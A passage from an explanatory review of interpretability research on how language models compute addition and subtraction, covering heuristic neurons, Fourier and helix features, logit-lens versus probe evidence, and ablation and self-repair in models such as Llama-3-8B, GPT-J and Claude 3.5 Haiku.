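| 2 | 83.4% from 2, 85.1% from 6 | 84.8% from 7, 91.3% from 1 |
| 3 | 55.2% from 1, 53.4% from 7 | 65.6% from 6, 69.3% from 2 |
| 4 | 29.9% from 0, 29.1% from 8 | 38.8% from 5, 58.0% from 3 |
| 5 | 21.9% from 9 | 36.8% from 4 |

The decline is less steep for some other digits. Changing the last digit to 3, for example, worked at least 82% of the time from any starting digit. Du and colleagues noticed that changing to a more distant digit was harder, and they suspect the model represents numbers on a helix, which would place the last digits around a circle.

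The edits were less successful for subtraction and in other models. For subtraction, Du and colleagues started from 640 neurons and edited the top 150 for each digit, which changed the ones digit as intended in 61.4% of cases. For addition, the average success rate was 49.4% in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and 42.3% in Llama-3-70B. It isn't clear how many neurons they edited in the 70B model, since the text gives 50 but the table's caption gives 640.

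They attribute the imperfect control to superposition, in which one neuron takes part in several unrelated representations. If they are right, removing or editing a neuron for its role in one rule also disturbs whatever else it does.

### Is a large enough bag an algorithm?

A set of heuristics can also be a robust algorithm, although Nikankin and colleagues contrast the two. For example, a system could have ten rules for the last digit of the result and 100 rules for the range it falls in (0 to 9, 10 to 19, and so on up to 990 to 999). Each active rule adds the same amount to the score of every answer that fits it. For 226 − 68, the rules "ends in 8" and "between 150 and 159" are active, and 158 scores highest because it is the only answer that fits both. If the right rules are always active, this system correctly answers every problem with a result from 0 to 999.

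*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which studies a different task, defines a heuristic as a simple rule that does not implement the correct rule over all possible inputs. It calls a weighted combination of such rules "heuristic aggregation". By analogy, each of the 110 rules would be a heuristic, although their combination never makes a mistake. Finding heuristic neurons therefore doesn't settle whether the whole system is an algorithm.

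One could distinguish an algorithm from a bag of heuristics by how much the description of the computation can be shortened. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) proposes that an algorithm should give a succinct and intelligible description of the programs that implement it. The 110 rules easily meet this standard, because "find the last digit and the range" describes them all. Llama-3-8B would meet it if a few general principles could predict what the 3,200 neurons do, including the model's mistakes, but not if we had to list the neurons one by one. Without a limit on the length of the list, almost any computation could count as a bag of heuristics.

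Baeumel and colleagues offer a shorter description, arguing that Llama-3-8B has separate groups of MLP neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds digits. In their example, the model is solving 347 + 231 = 578, and they replace the activations of the ones group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. Only the last digit of the answer changes, giving 573. Across 200 pairs of additions without carries, swapping the hundreds group produced exactly the intended answer 68.5% of the time, compared with 51% for the ones group and 33% for the tens group.

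Baeumel and colleagues then examined the neurons that best distinguished the digit sums within each group and found patterns much like the heuristics. The ones group included a neuron for even results, and the hundreds group included one for results from 900 to 999. They suggest that heuristic neurons may be parts of digit-by-digit circuits instead of an alternative to them. They call this comparison preliminary because it relies on inspecting plots of a limited number of neurons.

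Their groups are also far larger than the circuit of Nikankin and colleagues. On average, about 60% of a layer's MLP neurons belong to at least one group, compared with the 1.5% that were enough for high faithfulness in that circuit. The groups also don't seem to handle carrying. When the replacement activations came from a sum whose ones digits add up to more than 9, the last digit of the model's answer tended to change, but usually without the extra 1 being added to the tens. A complete column method needs this carry, so some other part of the model presumably provides it.

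Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their rules reflect patterns people can recognise, and that the model may divide the problem up in other ways. They also note that column methods need numbers split into digits, so models whose tokenizers do this might work differently. Later work has nonetheless built on the classification, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) applies it to sums written as symbols, text and code.

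The labels also leave much of the calculation unexplained. A neuron that is active whenever the result ends in 8 can help produce 158, but its input must already contain enough information to determine that 226 − 68 ends in 8. A neuron can detect a range more easily, using the approximate sizes of the operands. The last digit repeats every ten numbers, so detecting it takes some periodic information about the operands. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features, which are periodic, but regard them as only part of the mechanism, with many heuristics built on top.

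## Do the models add with Fourier features, and does attention compute too?

Several studies propose that models represent numbers as positions on circles and add them by adding angles. This representation would give the late MLPs the periodic information about the operands that last-digit neurons need.

### Adding on a circle

If we place the whole numbers around a circle so that every tenth number lands on the same spot, each step is 36 degrees. That puts 7 at 252 degrees and 5 at 180. Adding the angles gives 432 degrees, which is a full turn plus 72. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. To subtract, we turn the other way. For 226 − 68, the angles are 216 and 288 degrees. Their difference is −72 degrees, the same position as 288, so the result ends in 8.

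A position on such a circle is a Fourier feature, a periodic encoding of a number. In this account, the network stores the point's two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, and not the angle itself. For a circle with period T, let w = 360°/T. The coordinates of the sum are then:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

Every term multiplies a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Adding separate contributions from a and b can't replace these products, as shown by the circle with period 2, which only separates even numbers from odd ones. Suppose f(a) + g(b) were +1 whenever a + b is even and −1 whenever it is odd. Then f(0) + g(0) and f(1) + g(1) would both be +1, so the four terms would add up to 2. But f(0) + g(1) and f(1) + g(0) would both be −1, so the same four terms would also have to add up to −2.

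The residual stream only adds, so the products must come from a non-linear step. An ordinary MLP neuron can approximate them. If it squared an input of cos wa + cos wb, the result would include 2 × cos wa × cos wb. The gated MLPs in Llama 3 do this more directly, because each neuron multiplies two different readings of the stream. Attention also multiplies, because it scales whatever it copies by an attention weight that depends on the contents of the stream. So the architecture allows attention to do part of the addition.

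One circle gives only a number's remainder, but several circles together can nearly determine the number. Each score in this table is the cosine of the angle between a candidate and 158 on one circle. It is 1 if they share a position and −1 if they are opposite.

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
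| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 160 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 163 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 258 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

157 and 158 are almost at the same point on the circle with period 100, but on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. 258 is at the same point as 158 on every circle, because 100 is a multiple of every period, so the model also needs some measure of overall size. Among the other candidates, 148 and 168 come closest to matching 158. A slightly noisy model that added this way should therefore often be wrong by exactly 10.

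### Origins in modular addition

The idea comes from small models trained only on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Nanda and colleagues (2023) described a one-layer transformer that solved this task by adding angles, a method now called the Clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that other small transformers used an alternative, the Pizza algorithm, in which the MLP has to convert half the sum's angle into the full angle.

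In a recent model of this kind, attention only moves the operands. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to add modulo 59, where each operand was a number or a letter assigned a number earlier in the prompt. The final token attends to the two numbers, and the vector that enters the MLP is almost exactly the sum of one contribution from each. Linear probes can predict the model's answer after this MLP but not before it. When the researchers ran only this last part of the model on every pair of numbers, it got 99.94% right. The inputs to the MLP's neurons are sums of a wave in one operand and a wave in the other, as the Clock account predicts.

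But this model has only one MLP, while a language model has dozens. It was also trained from scratch on a task that wraps around, which ordinary addition doesn't do.

### Filtering the waves out of GPT-2-XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for periodic features in GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers. They fine-tuned it on sums of two numbers up to 260, such as "Put together 15 and 93", until it got 99.74% of unseen sums right.

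The researchers applied the logit lens to the output of every attention layer and every MLP to get a score for each number up to 520. They split each set of scores into waves. In the last 15 layers, the scores from both attention and MLPs had strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. (On whole numbers, a wave of period 2.5 repeats every 5 steps.) Only the scores from MLPs had strong waves with long periods as well. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raises the scores of all the even numbers, while most MLPs raise the scores of numbers close to 108, the correct answer.

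Zhou and colleagues therefore distinguish "approximation", which is finding the rough size of the answer, from "classification", which is finding its remainder. To see which components do each job, they removed the parts of the outputs that produce either the short waves, with periods up to about 10, or the longer ones. The table gives the accuracy after each removal.

| Components filtered | Without long waves | Without short waves |
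|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without the MLPs' low-frequency Fourier features, the model was typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but got the last digit right. Without attention's high-frequency features, it was wrong by less than 6. The researchers conclude from these errors that the MLPs mainly approximate the answer and attention mainly does the modular addition.

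However, attention and the MLPs each seem able to compensate when the other can't supply the remainder. Removing the short waves from attention lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points and removing them from the MLPs lowers it by 2, but removing them from both lowers it by 73. The MLPs must therefore still supply the remainder for most sums when attention can't.

### The helix in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, worked with models that they didn't fine-tune, mainly GPT-J on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. After the first layer, the state at a number's token varies periodically with the number and also along a roughly straight line. A circle stretched out along a line is a helix, so they model the state as:

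helix(a) = C × [a, cos(360°a/T) and sin(360°a/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a matrix that they fit to the data. The formula uses nine functions of a to describe a state of 4,096 numbers.

They tested the fit by activation patching. For 42 + 17, for example, they would run the model with another first operand, overwrite the state at that operand's token with the helix for 42, and measure how much the logit of 59 rose. The table compares the helix's effect with that of patching in the true state, its nine main directions of variation (principal components), or a fitted polynomial with nine terms. Each figure is the largest effect at any layer.

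| Task | True state | Nine principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the true state's effect. The fit still works for numbers left out of the fitting, but a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order has no such effect. Removing the helix's directions from the state damages addition about as much as removing the whole state. So GPT-J seems to use the helix when it adds.

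Kantamneni and Tegmark then trace the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the final token.
2. MLPs 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for a + b.
3. MLPs 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits for the answer.

The fixed-answer test by Stolfo and colleagues also placed GPT-J's change from operands to total between MLPs 18 and 19.

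The evidence for the second and third steps comes partly from single neurons. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons are enough for it to answer 80% of the prompts correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the input to each of these neurons as a mixture of linear terms and waves in a, b and a + b. The waves in a and b dominate up to layer 18, and the waves in a + b dominate from layer 19 on. Replacing the real inputs with these fitted ones keeps about 75% of the performance.

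They also couldn't find the multiplication. They suspect that the MLPs use the identity for cos w(a + b), but they could show only that the MLPs take in waves in a and b and output waves in a + b. The helix covers only numbers below 100. The main linear direction in GPT-J's states jumps at 100, so the model seems to represent three-digit numbers differently. This may be related to Yan's finding in Llama-3-8B that the direction for a tens digit in the 400s mostly fails for numbers in the 700s.

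### Does attention add, or only carry?

The filtering results suggest that attention performs modular addition. If it does, no layer boundary can cleanly separate moving the operands from computing with them. The heads of GPT-J offer only weak support for this. Kantamneni and Tegmark picked out 20 heads that together have 84% of the effect of all 448, and sorted them by what they read and write.

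| Heads | Layers | Attend to | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9 to 14, two of them in 16 and 18 | The operands | The operands' helices, mostly for later MLPs |
| 4 | 15 to 18 | The operands and the final token | Both operands and the sum |
| 5 | 24 to 26, one of them in 19 | The final token | The sum's helix, straight to the logits |

Only the four mixed heads could help create the sum. Treating them as mixed matters only a little. Treating all 20 heads as carrying either the operands or the sum means the helices recover 70% of the heads' effect, down from almost 80%.

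The five late heads suggest another explanation for the filtering results. These heads read a sum that MLPs have already computed at the final token and write it out again. A head like this in GPT-2-XL would also produce short waves that peak at the right answer, and filtering them out would hurt accuracy even if attention did none of the addition.

The filter also applies to the attention layers that bring in the operands. If the operands arrive in the same periodic code that the output matrix reads, removing the short waves would erase their last digits, the 5 of 15 and the 3 of 93. The later MLPs would then get the last digit wrong, producing small errors like those Zhou and colleagues observed. The test therefore shows that attention's short waves matter, but not that attention calculates with them.

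In Llama-3-8B, late attention can't be essential, because Yan removed all of it from layer 17 on with almost no loss. Earlier attention might still combine something as it fetches the operands. In GPT-2-XL, one could filter the late heads that read from the operand tokens separately from those that read from the final token. If only the final-token heads mattered, copying would be the simpler explanation.

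### Multiplication inside layer 18 of Llama

The sum's helix had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that Llama's gated MLPs allow other methods. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) has since examined Llama's layer 18 MLP, using ordinary sums and questions such as "what month is six months after August?"

The researchers trained a search for small parts of the final token's state that each represent a single quantity, such as the starting month. Swapping the part for the starting month between two prompts just before the layer 18 MLP gave the expected answer over 95% of the time. After that MLP, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, but swapping the part for the resulting month worked almost every time.

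The model answers the calendar question by ordinary addition. Copying the relevant part of the state from "6 + 8 =" into a months question makes it answer February, the 14th month if we keep counting past December. Copying from "six months after August" into a sum makes it answer 14 or 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that counting months doesn't require the model to represent hundreds. Circles whose periods all divide 100 would also produce a tie between 14 and 114.

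Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP, perform most of the computation. Setting them to zero reduces accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduces it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group's response to the sum repeats with its period, and the group writes to the circle with the same period.

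Each neuron's activation is the product of two values, called the gate and the up projection. In neuron 8887, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the up projection responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Their product is large only when both conditions hold, as in "six hours after 15:00". The trigonometric identities require this kind of product, and here it occurs in a model of useful size.

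On the calendar and clock questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one operand with each projection, but on plain sums such as 6 + 8, they all read a mix of both operands with each projection. Feucht and colleagues also found that the operands of these sums were already partly fused before layer 18, so some of the combining may happen earlier. Keeping only the 28 neurons mainly hurts performance on sums of two large numbers, and the researchers think they probably missed some neurons with long periods.

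The researchers could also steer the answer by moving the state to a new position on all the circles at once, but they had to make the circles ten times their normal size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the same study, calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, without assuming that numbers lie on circles. They trained a replacement for the model's MLPs, built from 30 million "features" that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced which features influence which on a single prompt. For "calc: 36+59=", they found two paths at the equals sign:

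- The approximate path goes from "add something near 57" to "something near 36 plus something near 60", and then to "the sum is near 92".
- The last-digit path goes from "add something ending in 9" to "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9", and then to "the sum ends in 5".

Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the paths together give the right answer. The diagram contains no separate step for carrying the 1, because the approximate path determines the tens digit. If its estimate fell below 90, 85 would be closer and the answer would be 10 too low.

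The feature in the middle of the last-digit path works like one cell of a memorised addition table. It is also active outside sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped this feature for the one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, so the feature has a causal effect on the last digit.

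When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, but that doesn't match the paths the researchers traced.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are successes. The method also treats the model's attention patterns as fixed, so its diagrams would not show it if Claude did part of the addition by varying how strongly it attends to 36 or 59.

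### Are circles and heuristics two descriptions of the same thing?

The heuristics account of Nikankin and colleagues includes neurons that fire for results with a certain last digit or remainder. Such a neuron is periodic by definition, since its pattern repeats every 10 numbers or fewer. In fact, we can write the rule "n ends in 8" exactly as a sum of waves, with d = n − 8:

rule(n) = 1/10 × [1 + 2 cos 36°d + 2 cos 72°d + 2 cos 108°d + 2 cos 144°d + cos 180°d]

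This equals 1 if n ends in 8 and 0 for any other whole number. The waves have periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, which include all four of the short periods in GPT-2-XL. Conversely, ten last-digit rules with the right weights add up to any wave of period 10. So finding last-digit neurons is no evidence against Fourier features, or vice versa.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) cautions that strong periodic components in a model's number representations don't guarantee that those representations cleanly separate numbers with different remainders. According to the paper, earlier studies documented the periodic components without testing for this separation.

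The two accounts predict different responses to neighbouring digits. A neuron carrying a single period-10 wave that peaks at 8 would respond to 7 and 9 at 81% of full strength, while a neuron following a strict digit rule for 8 would not respond to either. The edits by Du and colleagues support the wave account, since they usually worked better between digits close together on the circle.

The accounts also differ in how orderly the computation should be. A bag of heuristics could contain any mixture of rules, but the 28 neurons in layer 18 fall into groups with a few periods, and the groups divide the sum between them. That arrangement looks more like an algorithm because one sentence can describe it.

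The circles explain range rules less well. One neuron in Llama-3-8B is highly active for differences between 150 and 180. A wave of period 100 that peaked there would also peak between 50 and 80 and between 250 and 280. Explaining the neuron therefore requires a longer wave or the linear part of the helix, together with a threshold. Kantamneni and Tegmark also note that some of the Llama-3-8B neurons shown by Nikankin and colleagues look unlike anything in their own study of GPT-J.

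The two accounts seem to conflict less over what single neurons do than over how well organised those neurons are as a group. Claude's two paths fit either account, because the last-digit path is periodic and the approximate path is a series of range rules.

### How exact is addition on circles?

The Clock algorithm is exact in principle, but GPT-J still gets some two-digit sums wrong. Of its wrong numeric answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the last step, where the final logits contain a strong wave of period 10 that also raises the logits for the numbers 10 above and 10 below the answer. They first suspected a failure to carry, but sums that require a carry from the ones digit were no more common among the answers that were 10 too low than among the other errors.

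Zhou and colleagues saw similar errors in other models. After four solved examples, 93% of GPT-J's errors were multiples of 10, as were 73% of those of Phi-2, a smaller open model. All of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's errors were multiples of 10. But errors alone can't show what happens inside a closed model, because an estimate combined with a last-digit rule would produce the same ones.

Circles may still be more precise than a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations and tried to add numbers by adding their positions along it. The line fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but on sums with answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself.

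Models seem to fail in another way on longer numbers. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises work on ten-digit sums in which errors tend to be off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits. It also cites a finding that how closely a model's output representation follows sine waves predicts how accurate its arithmetic is.

### Do the circles cover other operations?

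Subtraction only needs one of the angles reversed, and the helix does about as well on a − 23 as on addition. Multiplication is harder to explain because the identities for adding two angles don't repeat a turn a variable number of times. To get the last digit of 7 × 3, for example, the model would have to turn by 252 degrees three times, with the number of turns depending on the other operand.

The patching results support the same conclusion. The helix recovers only about two-thirds of the true state's effect on a × 1.5, and for division by 5 it does no better than a polynomial. These tests also fix one of the two numbers, so they provide little evidence about products such as 17 × 23. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition and did not include questions that count backwards, such as which month comes four months before July. The heuristics account covers all four operators, although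 a list of rules can be extended to new cases more easily than a single formula can.

### What does training change?

The strongest evidence that attention does modular arithmetic comes from GPT-2-XL fine-tuned on addition, while studies of GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning attribute most of the computation to MLPs. Fine-tuning could have taught GPT-2-XL to use attention more, but differences in size, architecture and original training could also explain the results. Zhou and colleagues found the same short waves in the attention and MLP outputs of GPT-J and Phi-2 without fine-tuning, but the presence of these waves doesn't show how much each component contributes.

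The Fourier features seem to come from pretraining. GPT-2-XL's pretrained number embeddings have strong components with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch on addition alone, these components didn't appear, and the model reached 94.4% accuracy with frequent off-by-one errors. GPT-2 small reached 54% when trained from scratch, but 100% when the researchers gave it pretrained number embeddings and trained everything else from scratch.

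They conclude that pretraining is crucial for this mechanism. *Convergent Evolution* qualifies this by finding that, in models trained from scratch on addition, the tokenizer determines whether Fourier structure emerges.

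## At which layer does the result first exist?

In Llama-3-8B, a linear probe can decode the result of a calculation from the final token's state after layer 16, but the logit lens doesn't show it clearly until around layer 24. The layers in between, a quarter of the model's 32, are either still computing the result or preparing a finished result for output, depending on which method we trust.

The figure of 16 comes from Nikankin and colleagues, who trained their probes on two-operand problems that the model answered correctly. The probes recovered the answer with high accuracy only at the final token and only from layer 16 on. Mamidanna and colleagues applied the logit lens to A + B + C and measured how often the correct answer was among the three highest-scoring tokens. This rate became high around layer 24, both in the full model and in their reduced version.

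The gap remained when *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) used both instruments on two-operand additions in a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the extra operand does not seem to fully explain it.

| Measurement at the final token | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe for the sum, among ten neighbours such as 500 to 509 | Near chance up to layer 8, sharp rise around layer 16, nearly 100% from layer 19 |
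| Probe for carries | Rises from about layer 14, nearly 100% by layer 19 |
| Probe for one digit of any three-digit sum | Levels off at high accuracy only after layer 28 |
| Logit lens: first layer with the correct token on top | Layers 23 to 31, most often layer 30 |

The lens figures cover 1,000 sums. The layer numbers may be one too high, because Yan's equations count layers from 0 but the plot runs to layer 32. The paper also gives the most common layer as 28 in one place.

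Probes for what looks like the same information succeed at different layers. The sums from 500 to 509 differ only in their last digit, so a probe needs only that digit to tell them apart, and it succeeds by layer 19. A probe for the last digit of any three-digit sum needs about nine more layers. This is probably because the model encodes a digit differently depending on the rest of the number, as *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* found. One linear rule can then work for the sums just above 500 even though no single rule works for all sums.

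### How the output matrix can miss an answer

Suppose a model's residual stream has only two dimensions and the model has to choose between 158 and 168. Its output matrix uses the first coordinate as the logit for 158 and its negative as the logit for 168. The states below are invented.

| | State if the answer is 158 | State if the answer is 168 | Logit of 158 minus logit of 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
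| After layer 16 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0 in both cases |
| After layer 20 | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) | 4 or −4 |

After layer 16, a probe that uses the second coordinate is always right, but the logit lens shows a tie. An MLP in layer 20 then reads the second coordinate and writes to the first, and the lens shows the answer. Both readings are correct, because the state separates the two answers from layer 16 on, but in a form that the output matrix can use only after layer 20.

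Llama-3-8B has plenty of room for such hidden answers. Its state has 4,096 dimensions, and the output matrix's rows for the numbers 0 to 999 span at most 1,000 of them. The other dimensions don't directly affect which number scores highest. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) notes more generally that the logit lens measures alignment with one particular linear projection, not whether some linear rule could extract the information.

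*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) found a large gap of this kind in counting. On states averaged over several positions, probes recovered a count almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), while the logit lens was right at most 23.4% of the time. The lens reached 41.6% at the position where the model answers. The count probe's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.035 with the output matrix's rows, compared with 0.115 for a probe that predicted the model's next token.

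The mismatch also changes with depth. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the statistics of two states differ more when more layers separate them, often with a sharp change at the final layer. It measured a systematic error of about 4 to 5 bits in the logit lens at most layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this problem representational drift.

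The tuned lens corrects for the drift by learning a translation for each layer:

logits at layer l = output matrix × (W_l × state after layer l + b_l)

Training adjusts W_l and b_l until these logits match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the logits show what the model is likely to predict, not what it is computing, and that the translation can skip intermediate steps. The tuned lens might therefore show 158 at a layer where the model has the information that determines 158 but has not yet computed it.

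Probes have a similar weakness: the operands have only just reached the final token at layer 16, so a probe there may be combining them itself. The logit lens can't learn to add, because its matrix is fixed. When it shows an answer, the answer is already in output form.

Yan's probe for the sum also starts to improve after layer 8, well before the operands need to arrive. Mamidanna and colleagues' reduced model gets nearly all its three-operand sums right even though it has no information about the other tokens' numbers before layer 15. So the early information is probably real but not necessary for getting these sums right.

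### Early decoding in a good and a bad calculator

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* uses the logit lens, which it calls early decoding, to compare GPT-NeoX-20B with GPT-2 XL. The researchers read the final token's state twice in each layer, after attention and after the MLP. They used four sets of 500 problems, such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". The layer numbers below start at 0 instead of the paper's 1, so GPT-NeoX's last layer is 43.

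| Problems | GPT-NeoX accuracy | GPT-2 XL accuracy | Where the correct result emerges in GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers up to 99 | 97% | 8% | From layer 25, top prediction by layers 31 to 33 |
| Addition, numbers up to 520 | 79% | 0% | Layers 34 to 39, with a final jump at layer 43 |
| Subtraction, numbers up to 99 | 100% | 6% | Layers 24 to 29 |
| Subtraction, numbers up to 520 | 95% | 0% | Layers 34 to 37 |

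Number tokens become more likely many layers before the correct number does. On the larger additions, their total probability after the MLP rises sharply around layer 8. But the predicted numbers have little relation to the correct result until about layer 34, and no number is the most likely token until the last layer. After attention in layer 27, the most likely number is already much closer in size to the correct result, so the model may have a rough estimate before it has the exact result.

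The researchers suggest that GPT-NeoX recognises a numerical task at layer 8. The evidence is weak, because GPT-2 XL predicts numbers from its first layer, and the researchers point out that it can't have identified the task by then. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also finds the logit lens's early-layer readings hard to trust. In those layers, the logit lens shows mostly rare tokens, while the tuned lens shows mostly common ones.

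Large results may appear later because the model uses a different method for harder problems, as the researchers suggest. Errors may cause part of the delay in addition, since the averages include the 21% of problems the model got wrong. But errors can't explain much of the delay in subtraction, where the model got 95% of the larger problems right.

The study also claims that GPT-NeoX usually brings in only one operand explicitly. The first operand is the top prediction after some attention layer in 49% of the larger additions, and the second in 45%, but in 64% of cases where one appears, the other doesn't. It concludes that the model treats one operand as the input to a function and gradually transforms the other into the result.

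Their own interventions suggest another explanation, that an operand may be present even if it never appears in the lens. When they replaced the layer 13 attention output at the final token with the output from a prompt that had a different operator, the probability of the correct answer fell by more than 30%. The lens doesn't reliably show the plus sign until layer 36, so the operator can apparently affect the answer more than 20 layers before the lens shows it.

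The same problem weakens their explanation of why GPT-NeoX solves at most 12% of three-operand problems. The lens showed one operand or none in 62% of these problems, and the researchers take this as a sign that too little information reached the final token. But the lens often shows only one operand on two-operand problems too, and the model solves most of those.

In GPT-2 XL, the predictions after attention look much like those after the MLPs, and both include the operands. The top predicted number moves towards the right size in the later middle layers, then away from it near the end. The researchers conclude that good arithmetic depends on a division of labour between attention and MLPs, but a comparison of two models that differ in size and training can't establish this. A clean division may not be necessary, since attention and MLPs both write periodic information about the answer in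 the GPT-2 XL that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned to add.

### Removing components one at a time

Reading a state doesn't show whether the model uses what it contains. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* tested this on ten components of Llama-3-8B, starting from the reduced model for three-operand sums. Using 99 prompts that the full model answered correctly, the researchers set the output of one component at a time to zero. The table gives the results for the five components after the reading period.

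| Component | Accuracy without it | Correct answer in the logit lens of its output |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 20 | 0.737 | In the top five for 5% of prompts |
| MLP 29 | 1.000 | In the top five for 39% |
| MLP 31 | 0.990 | In the top five for 57% |
| Head 26.3 | 1.000 | In the top three for 39% |
| Head 28.18 | 1.000 | In the top three for 46% |

MLP 20 matters most, although its output is the least similar to the answer's direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.036. Its output also points slightly away from the incoming state, so it isn't just amplifying what is already in the residual stream.

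To see which operands MLP 20 depends on, the researchers patched in its output from prompts that differed in one operand. The model switched to the other prompt's answer about a quarter of the time, whichever operand they changed. They conclude that MLP 20 builds features that later layers use. The lens also shows no partial sum such as A + B in MLP 20's output, but it could miss one for the same reason it misses the total.

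The size of MLP 20's effect depends on how it is removed. Setting its output to zero lowers accuracy by 26 percentage points, while replacing the output with a context-aware average lowers accuracy by 19. The larger drop may occur partly because zeroing gives later layers an unusual state. For MLPs 29 and 31, the averaging method causes no drop in accuracy.

Readability and necessity are therefore different properties. One of the AI agents in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, described seven of the ten components wrongly, often because it treated a lens reading as evidence of a causal role. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly and the other two partly correctly.

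A model can output a wrong answer even when a probe can read the correct one from its last layer. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers. From one final-layer state, their probes could recover both the digit the model was about to write and the correct digit, including when the two differed.

### Backups and compensation

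The agent study also found backup heads, like those Wang and colleagues saw in GPT-2 small. Three heads can bring the third operand to the final token.

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15.3 | 0.747 |
| 15.31 | 0.980 |
| 16.1 | No drop |
| 15.3 and 15.31 | 0.414 |
| 15.3, 15.31 and 16.1 | 0.121 |

The three separate losses add up to about 27 percentage points, but removing all three heads together reduces accuracy by 88. Single removals also make the third operand look least important, but only because it has backups. Removing the main head for the first operand reduces accuracy to 0.192, and removing the one for the second reduces it to 0.374.

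Heads 15.3 and 15.31 are redundant. They are in the same layer and receive the same input, so removing one cannot change the other's output. A later component, however, can change its output when an earlier one is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in factual recall, where removing one attention layer makes another compensate. It also finds that late MLPs normally reduce the score of the most likely token. If an earlier layer contributes less to that score, these MLPs may subtract less, which would hide part of the loss.

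Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models of several families and sizes compensate when a single attention head is removed. The compensation usually restores only part of the head's direct effect, but the amount varies greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeds what was lost. They identify two causes. Removing the head's output changes the length of the final vector, so the model's last rescaling step can enlarge what remains. Small sets of neurons that normally suppress a prediction can also suppress it less after the head is removed.

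Compensation may bias comparisons between layers, because an earlier component has more layers after it that can make up for its loss. MLP 20 has 11 layers after it, so removing it may make its normal role look smaller than it is. Only the final rescaling follows MLP 31. The model can probably do without MLP 31 because earlier layers have already written enough of the answer.

Several designs reduce these problems, though each answers a slightly different question:

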